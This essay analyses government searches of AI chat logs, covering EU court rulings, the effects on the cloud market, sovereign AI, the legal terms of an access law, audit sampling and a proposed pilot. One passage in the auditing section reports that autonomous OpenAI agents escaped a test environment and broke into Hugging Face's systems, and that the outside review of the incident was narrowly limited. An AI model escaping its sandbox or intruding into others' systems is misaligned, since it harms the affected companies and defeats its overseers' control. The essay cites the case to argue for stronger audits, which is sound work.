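The entry on classifiers draws on *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case about French surveillance. The court allowed automated analysis of everyone's phone and internet records, but not the contents of their communications, and only during a serious and genuine threat to national security that was present or foreseeable. A court or independent body had to be able to review the measure, and a person had to re-examine each match before the authorities acted against anyone. Judges would probably be at least as strict about the contents of chats, and would be unlikely to allow a permanent search for scammers.

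American officials can fairly complain of a double standard. EU treaties leave national security largely to member states, several of which intercept communications in bulk. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, accepted bulk interception in principle in 2021 but required independent approval at the start. That argument is little help to an American company if a European regulator has ordered its customers to stop sending it data.

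### Did surveillance cost American cloud companies business?

After the 2013 leaks, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated that American cloud companies would lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion over three years. It reached the higher figure by assuming they would lose 20% of the foreign market to competitors. An analyst at Forrester, a research firm, thought losses across the whole IT services industry could reach $180 billion by 2016.

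Some customers did leave. In 2014, the German government announced that it would end a contract with the American phone company Verizon, partly because of concerns about surveillance. But Amazon's cloud revenue grew from about $3 billion in 2013 to about $12 billion in 2016. Synergy Research Group estimates that European companies' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held about 70% of it in 2025.

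This makes the forecast of a 20% loss of the foreign market look badly wrong, although American companies might have grown even faster without the leaks. Europeans had few alternatives that were as good and as cheap, and moving a company's software from one cloud to another is difficult.

Customers could react more strongly to government access to AI logs. An application that sends prompts to a model through an API is often easier to move to another provider than a company's whole computer system, and customers can choose from many capable models. Prompts also reveal more than many of the files that companies kept in the cloud in 2013. But an employer that depends on one company's agents for much of its programming may find leaving as hard as any cloud customer did.

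### Why governments want their own AI

Many governments now want "sovereign AI", meaning models or computing power under their own control. Concern about surveillance is one reason, and the risk of losing access is another. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

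A buyer who fears suddenly losing access needs a different solution from one who fears that American agencies will read its prompts. The solutions buyers choose can therefore help show which fear matters more to them.

| What the buyer does | Keeps prompts from US agencies? | Protects against a US cut-off? |
|---|---|---|
| Uses an American company's data centre in Europe | Not reliably | No |
| Keeps the logs in storage it controls | Partly | No |
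| Has backup contracts with several American companies | No | Only if the ban is limited to one company |
| Uses a European company's model on European servers | Mostly | Mostly |
| Runs an open-weight model on its own servers | Yes | Yes, for the version it has downloaded |

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 law, lets American authorities demand data that an American company controls anywhere in the world, including data stored in Europe. In June 2025, Microsoft's legal director in France told the French Senate that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never reach American authorities without France's approval. He was speaking about cloud services in general, but the same law would apply to stored prompts.

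France's defence ministry announced an agreement in January 2026 to use models from Mistral, a French company, on infrastructure that France controls. This protects against surveillance and loss of service, and it supports a French company, so it is unclear which motive mattered most. Buyers also often choose open-weight models to save money, particularly businesses that send millions of simple prompts. No published study appears to have measured how many buyers have rejected an American model specifically because of US government access.

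The clearest evidence that state access can drive customers away from an AI company involves DeepSeek, a Chinese company. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as unlawful. The commissioner objected that DeepSeek sent users' data to China without showing that it had equivalent protection there, and pointed to the Chinese authorities' extensive powers to obtain it. Businesses could still download DeepSeek's open-weight models and run them on European servers, so the objection was to where the prompts went, not to the model's quality or price.

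Most countries cannot become fully independent in AI. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the cost of training the leading models grows two to three and a half times each year, and that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used for such systems. They think smaller countries can more realistically control where models run and who holds the data. A harsh American program for searching logs would give those countries another reason to seek that control, even if they kept buying American models for less sensitive work.

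### Other governments could demand the same access

If the United States searched foreigners' chats for threats to Americans, India or Brazil could ask American companies for the same power to protect their own citizens. Both are large markets, so refusing would be costly for a company. Other governments might define a threat much more broadly to include criticism of officials, as China's reporting rules for providers already do.

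American companies can currently use the Stored Communications Act to refuse many such demands, unless the demands come from a country that has a special agreement with the United States. If courts decide that the Act does not cover chatbots, AI companies will lose that defence. They would also find it harder to argue that a search is technically impossible if they had already built the software to do it for the US government.

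The US government has objected when an ally sought similar power over Americans. In early 2025, the press revealed that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, including those of users outside Britain. American officials protested, and in August the director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. Later press reports described a new order limited to British users. The United States would have a weaker case against another order covering Americans if it were searching British users' chats.

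Executive Order 14086 already requires some reciprocity. The attorney general can open the review court to a country's residents only if that country has appropriate safeguards for Americans' data in its intelligence work. The EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein qualify, and the United States later added Britain and Switzerland. People in India, which OpenAI's chief executive has called the company's second-largest market, cannot use the court.

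### What allies would gain

Supporters of access can reply that foreigners would also be safer. The Russian espionage group described above attacked organisations mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, so its victims would have gained more than Americans from an earlier warning. The United States has sent Europeans tens of thousands of leads under the SWIFT agreement, and European governments have kept asking for more.

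These benefits help show that a program is necessary, a factor EU judges consider. But they do not replace a right to complain, because the people whose chats an agency reads are mostly not the people it protects. The argument is also stronger for close allies than for countries that would receive few warnings and have no access to the review court.

Sharing can even increase the intrusion. If the US government passed a German user's chats to German police, the police might obtain material that German law would not have let them collect. In Schrems II, the CJEU treated giving personal data to a public authority as an interference with privacy, whatever the authority does with it afterwards. An agreement could reduce this risk by requiring German police to meet the conditions that would apply if they requested the chats from the company.

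Governments can share much of the information that protects victims without sharing chats. A ministry under attack needs to know which servers the hackers use, what their malware looks like and which flaw they are exploiting. The United States could send those details to any country, even one it has no agreement with on users' data.

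## Writing the terms and checking that they are kept

A law that gives a government access to AI logs has to settle ten questions before anyone runs a search. The table gives a strict and a loose answer to each, with a sign that the rule is failing. The terms are for a search at the provider, but most would suit other kinds of access too.

| Term | Strict option | Loose option | Sign of failure |
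|---|---|---|---|
| Covered harms | A closed list of serious crimes | Any threat to public safety | Most searches cite the vaguest entry |
| Evidence | Specific facts about an account, address or text | A general description of a threat | Many requests give the same reasons in the same words |
| Approval | A judge or other outsider | A senior official in the agency | The approver hardly ever refuses or asks a question |
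| Emergencies | Danger to life, with review within two days | Any urgent case | A growing share of searches skip approval |
| Retention | Fixed deletion dates | As long as the data may be useful | Officials cannot say what they have deleted |
| Onward sharing | Only for the listed harms | Any agency with a lawful interest | Chats turn up in tax or immigration cases |
| Notice and redress | Officials tell users after a delay | Users may complain but never learn of a search | Nobody complains |
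| Foreigners | The same rules for everyone | Weaker rules for foreigners | Officials label doubtful cases as foreign |
| Payment and liability | Actual costs, and protection for obeying valid orders | A fee per match, and protection for any disclosure | Companies hand over more than the order requires |
| Expiry | Every approval ends on one date | Approvals outlast the law | Legislators keep extending the law without seeing results |

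### What officials may search for

A closed list of harms stops officials from stretching a phrase like "public safety" to cover a labor strike. It also stops them from searching for a danger that nobody foresaw, but legislators can add a new harm by public vote, as Congress did when it added drug trafficking to Section 702. Each entry should include a minimum scale. "An attack on the computers of a hospital, power company or government" is much narrower than "hacking".

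It would be safer to leave fraud off the first list. Fraud is so common that it could soon account for most searches, and a system that people accepted as a defence against mass killing would then mainly investigate theft. Leaving it out is still a difficult choice, because a search for scammers would be far more precise than a search for plotters.

The evidence requirement has to be lower than probable cause, or the system would add little to what targeted orders already allow. If it is too low, officials can search on a hunch. Requiring specific facts that link each selector to a listed harm is a reasonable middle standard.

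Software can prevent many of the remaining mistakes. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 68 FBI searches failed the basic legal test in the first year of the 2024 reforms to Section 702, and most involved typing errors or agents who forgot to apply the limits of the narrower search they had permission to run. Staff suggested building the approval form into the search system, but the FBI's software was too old. Starting searches automatically from the approved form might have prevented most of these failures.

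### Who approves a search

Agency lawyers are quick and know the subject, but they work for the organisation that wants the results. A judge is more independent but may not understand a question about toxins or malware. The law could have a judge decide, with help from a technical adviser who does not work for the agency.

At the FBI, the deputy director must approve searches for politicians and journalists, and political appointees may not take part in the decision. However, the FBI counts only its director as a political appointee. The ban therefore did not apply to Dan Bongino, the deputy director in 2025, who had not been a career FBI employee before the bureau appointed him to a career post. A rule that relies on job categories is weaker than one that sends sensitive requests outside the agency.

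Extra approvals also fail if staff have to remember them. In seven searches concerning the news media, an agent correctly marked the form as needing the deputy director's approval. The lawyer who approved the form did not remind the agent to get that approval, and the agent ran the searches without it. The software should block a search until every required person has signed.

The 2024 law lets agents skip approval in an emergency if a search could help prevent death or serious injury. This exception need not become routine, since ODNI reports that in the year to November 2025 the FBI made 3,486 approved searches with its tool for running many searches at once and never skipped approval for an emergency. An AI law could require officials to record their reasons before seeing any results, and to delete the results if a judge later rejects those reasons.

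### What happens to the results

Long retention helps when someone becomes a suspect years later, but it also preserves the private chats of people investigators have cleared. An agency could delete dismissed matches after 30 days and keep the rest while a case is open, with a judge reviewing each year whether the agency still needs them. The law should not require providers to store everyone's chats for longer. In the discussion Abdalla describes, participants noted that companies already have to weigh safety and personalisation against privacy when deciding how much to keep.

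A strict limit on sharing means that an analyst looking for a bomb-maker may have to ignore evidence of tax evasion. That is a real drawback, but without the limit, a search for bomb-makers becomes a search for every offence. An exception for danger to life would cover the cases in which withholding evidence would be hardest to defend.

Telling users about a search can warn a hacking group that investigators have found its accounts. But if officials never tell users, innocent people cannot get a mistake corrected. The law could require officials to notify users a year after opening their chats, unless a judge extends the delay. Users would also need an independent body that could order deletion or compensation.

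### Foreigners and providers

Using the same rules for Americans and foreigners means officials don't have to guess a user's nationality, which a log often does not show. Even the FBI sometimes mislabels searches. Justice Department lawyers checked 11,165 searches that the FBI had labelled as not concerning Americans and found that 66 did. One agent who relied on outdated guidance was responsible for 37 of them. Using the same rules would also be easier to defend in European courts, though weaker rules for foreigners would match current American intelligence law and save time.

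Participation could be voluntary or compulsory. Stein and colleagues consider voluntary arrangements more flexible, but warn that they can produce a biased picture because some companies share more than others. Criminals could also choose a provider that declined to take part. A search system therefore probably needs a law requiring at least the largest providers to participate.

The government should pay providers what a search costs them, because a fee for each match would give them a reason to release more accounts. Companies also need protection from lawsuits when they obey a valid order, and that protection should last as long as the order does. Congress had preserved this protection for existing Section 702 directives, but after the section lapsed, some commentators suggested that companies might resist those directives for fear of losing it, according to the Congressional Research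 Service.

### A suspected biological weapon

Suppose customs officers stop a parcel of laboratory equipment addressed to a false name. On the recipient's laptop, police find an unknown partner's email address and 150 words of a chatbot's reply about producing a toxin. They want to identify the partner.

Biological weapons are on the list of harms, and the police have specific facts from the parcel and laptop. They ask three providers to search for the address and the exact passage, with a limit of 20 accounts. There is no sign of an imminent attack, so they cannot use the emergency route. The judge asks a biologist whether the passage could come from ordinary research. The biologist thinks it might, so the judge allows the providers to report how many accounts match, but not yet the names.

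According to the count, four accounts received the passage, and one of them also uses the partner's address. The judge releases only that account's identity, since the other three may belong to scientists who asked about the same published paper. The parcel, passage and address together amount to probable cause, so the police then get a warrant for the partner's chats.

If the partner lives in Germany, the same rules apply. The police may give German officers the evidence they need to prevent an attack, but not unrelated chats about the partner's health or family. The provider charges for its work and keeps a record of the search. The partner learns of the search at trial or after a year, unless a judge extends the delay. If the account turns out to belong to an innocent person, officials delete the chats after 30 days but keep the record of the search for auditors.

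### A request to identify protest organisers

Suppose an interior ministry asks the same providers to identify everyone who has asked a chatbot for help organising a march on parliament. Organising a march is not a listed harm, so the judge refuses.

The ministry applies again, this time citing planned violence, because people broke two windows at the previous march. Planned attacks on people may be on the list, but broken windows do not meet the minimum scale. The ministry also has no evidence that the organisers broke them, and its description would match students, trade unionists and people asking how to get a permit. The judge refuses again. Although the march is tomorrow, an emergency only removes the wait for approval, so the ministry still needs evidence.

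Both refusals should stay on the record, and any other judge the ministry approaches should see them. If someone has threatened online to shoot police at the march, officers can seek a targeted order for that person's account.

Officials have justified comparable searches with a reason that was acceptable for only part of the group. An FBI analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, citing concern about foreign influence, but Justice Department lawyers found a sufficient link for only eight of the search terms. An approver therefore has to check the evidence for every search term on a list, not just the reason given for the whole list.

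### How many searches to check

Auditors can estimate how often officials break the rules by checking a random sample. If the true violation rate is *p*, the chance of finding no violations in *n* searches is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If the true violation rate were 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no violations only about 5% of the time. An auditor who finds none can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. A large program could still have dozens of violations at that rate. The table applies the calculation to 7,413 searches, the FBI's total of search terms for Americans in 2025.

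| Searches checked, with no violations found | Highest plausible violation rate | Violations that could remain among 7,413 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | about 1,030 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 74 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 22 |

The limit is higher if the sample contains violations. Justice Department lawyers found four in a random sample of 498 FBI searches that agents had labelled as not concerning Americans. That is 0.8%, but the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 1.8%.

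Random samples often miss rare abuses. If ten of the 7,413 searches had targeted protest organisers, a random sample of 300 would miss all ten about two-thirds of the time. Auditors should therefore check every search that involves politics, journalism or religion, every emergency search and every search that returned an unusually large number of people, and can then sample the rest.

Missing paperwork should count as a violation, because if auditors replaced missing files with complete ones, an agency could improve its results by losing records. When the Justice Department's inspector general audited 29 randomly selected FBI wiretap applications, the bureau could not find the supporting documents for four of them, according to Axios' *DOJ watchdog finds flaws in FISA process beyond Carter Page application* (2020).

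### Searches missing from the record

A compliance review can sample only the searches that the system recorded. The U.S. Department of Justice's *FBI Remedial Measures Produce ~ 98% Query Compliance Rate* reports that about 98% of the searches the department's lawyers reviewed in 2023 complied with the rules. In August 2024, the department's lawyers discovered a filter that let FBI agents search without leaving a record. If agents were already using the filter in 2023, the 98% figure did not cover those searches.

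The FBI now records use of that filter, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) notes. But the surveillance court still had concerns about filtering tools in March 2026, according to Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). An auditor should therefore start by listing every way staff can view, sort or summarise chats, whether or not the agency calls it a search.

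The auditor can then compare the agency's record with the providers' own records of what they released. A mismatch would reveal a missing entry even if someone at the agency had altered its record. The auditor could also run a few test searches without warning and check that each one appeared in both records.

### What an auditor needs to see

A recent investigation of OpenAI shows how easily a company can limit an outside review. Autonomous OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

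Auditors of log searches should be able to choose their own questions and work directly in the search system. The Justice Department lawyers who review FBI searches have no access to the bureau's main system, although they sometimes watch agents use it. Auditors also need the written reasons for each search, the approvals and refusals, a sample of the chats that officials opened, and the deletion records. The agency could remove informants' names from the published audit, but not the number of violations.

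If a search uses a classifier, the auditor must also be able to test the version that is running. Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit while varying the auditor's access to the model, number of queries and computing power. More queries and computing power helped more than access to the model's internal workings when the audit measured whether the model treated two groups differently. But internal access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped in the model's answer to a different question.

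These experiments mostly used small models built for the purpose, so they are only a guide. They suggest auditors could use a large set of test chats to check whether a classifier flags activists more often than other people. Auditors may not be able to tell from test chats alone whether the agency has given them false results.

Audits also require a working oversight body. The PCLOB is supposed to have five members and needs three to conduct official oversight business. In April 2026 it had too few, so its staff had to publish a report on Section 702 under a special policy for that situation (Nextgov/FCW). The law could suspend new searches whenever the oversight body has lacked a quorum for 90 days, which would give a government that wanted to keep searching a reason to fill the seats.

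### Measuring whether the searches help

The number of useful leads that investigators could not have obtained another way is a better measure of a program than the list of successes agencies usually offer in its defense. Fifteen intelligence reports cited records from the phone records program that replaced the NSA's bulk collection. Only two gave the FBI information it did not already have, according to Setzer (2020), in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*. After one of those two, the FBI looked into a person and took no further action. The other led it to open an investigation.

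To make such a count for AI logs, investigators would write down before each search what they already knew and which other methods they could try. Someone outside the case would later judge whether the search had added anything. The agency could also delay a randomly chosen half of the non-urgent searches by 30 days while investigators used their usual methods. If they found the suspect without the logs, the search would at most have saved time.

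The agency should also record searches that fail. Only 38% of the FBI's searches for Americans returned anything in 2024, according to Nextgov/FCW, so a list of successes would leave out most searches. The record should include the number of innocent people whose chats officials opened, since exposing 500 people for each useful lead would be much harder to justify than exposing five.

A fall in attacks after the program began would be weaker evidence, because attackers may have changed their methods or companies may have improved their defences. It would help to compare a harm the program covered with a similar one it did not. For example, if officials could search only for attacks on hospitals, an evaluator could compare those attacks with attacks on retailers.

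Evaluators also need to look for useful searches that nobody ran, given the concern that FBI agents have become too hesitant to search. After an attack, they could check whether officials had enough evidence beforehand to justify a search and, if so, whether it would have found the attacker.

### A proposed pilot

Stein and colleagues recommend that governments gather information about AI use step by step, checking whether each kind is useful before asking for more. A small pilot could test whether log searches are useful before governments ask for more of them. The figures below are a proposal, and legislators could change them before the pilot starts but not after seeing the results.

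| Feature | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Harms | Biological and chemical weapons, and attacks on the computers of hospitals, utilities and governments |
| Providers | Two large AI companies and one cloud reseller |
| Searches | Exact addresses, account names or passages of at least 100 words, with no classifiers |
| Size | At most 600 searches, each limited to 50 matching accounts |
| Length | 12 months, then three months without searches while auditors report |
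| Audit | A check of all 600 searches |
| Immediate stop | Any search missing from the record, or any deliberate search for protesters, journalists or political opponents |
| Stop after 300 searches | No useful lead that other methods would have missed |
| End after 600 searches | Fewer than six such leads, or more than six serious violations |

The rule for stopping after 300 searches uses the same arithmetic as the audit. If none of the first 300 produces a unique and useful lead, the true success rate is probably below 1%. The final threshold of six leads also separates good programs from poor ones fairly well. A program with a 2% success rate would miss the threshold about 2% of the time, while one with a 0.5% rate would meet it about 8% of the time.

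All approvals would end after the twelfth month, and the agency would delete any chats it did not need for an open case. Continuing would require a new law, so a government that missed the target could not simply extend the pilot while looking for better results.

The pilot would probably provide much better evidence about hacking than about biological weapons. A year might pass without a credible weapons case, but that would not show that a search could never stop one. Legislators could keep a separate power for weapons cases, with a judge approving each search, even if the results for hacking were poor. They should decide whether to allow that exception before the pilot begins, because afterwards officials could use the possibility of a rare catastrophe to excuse almost any result.
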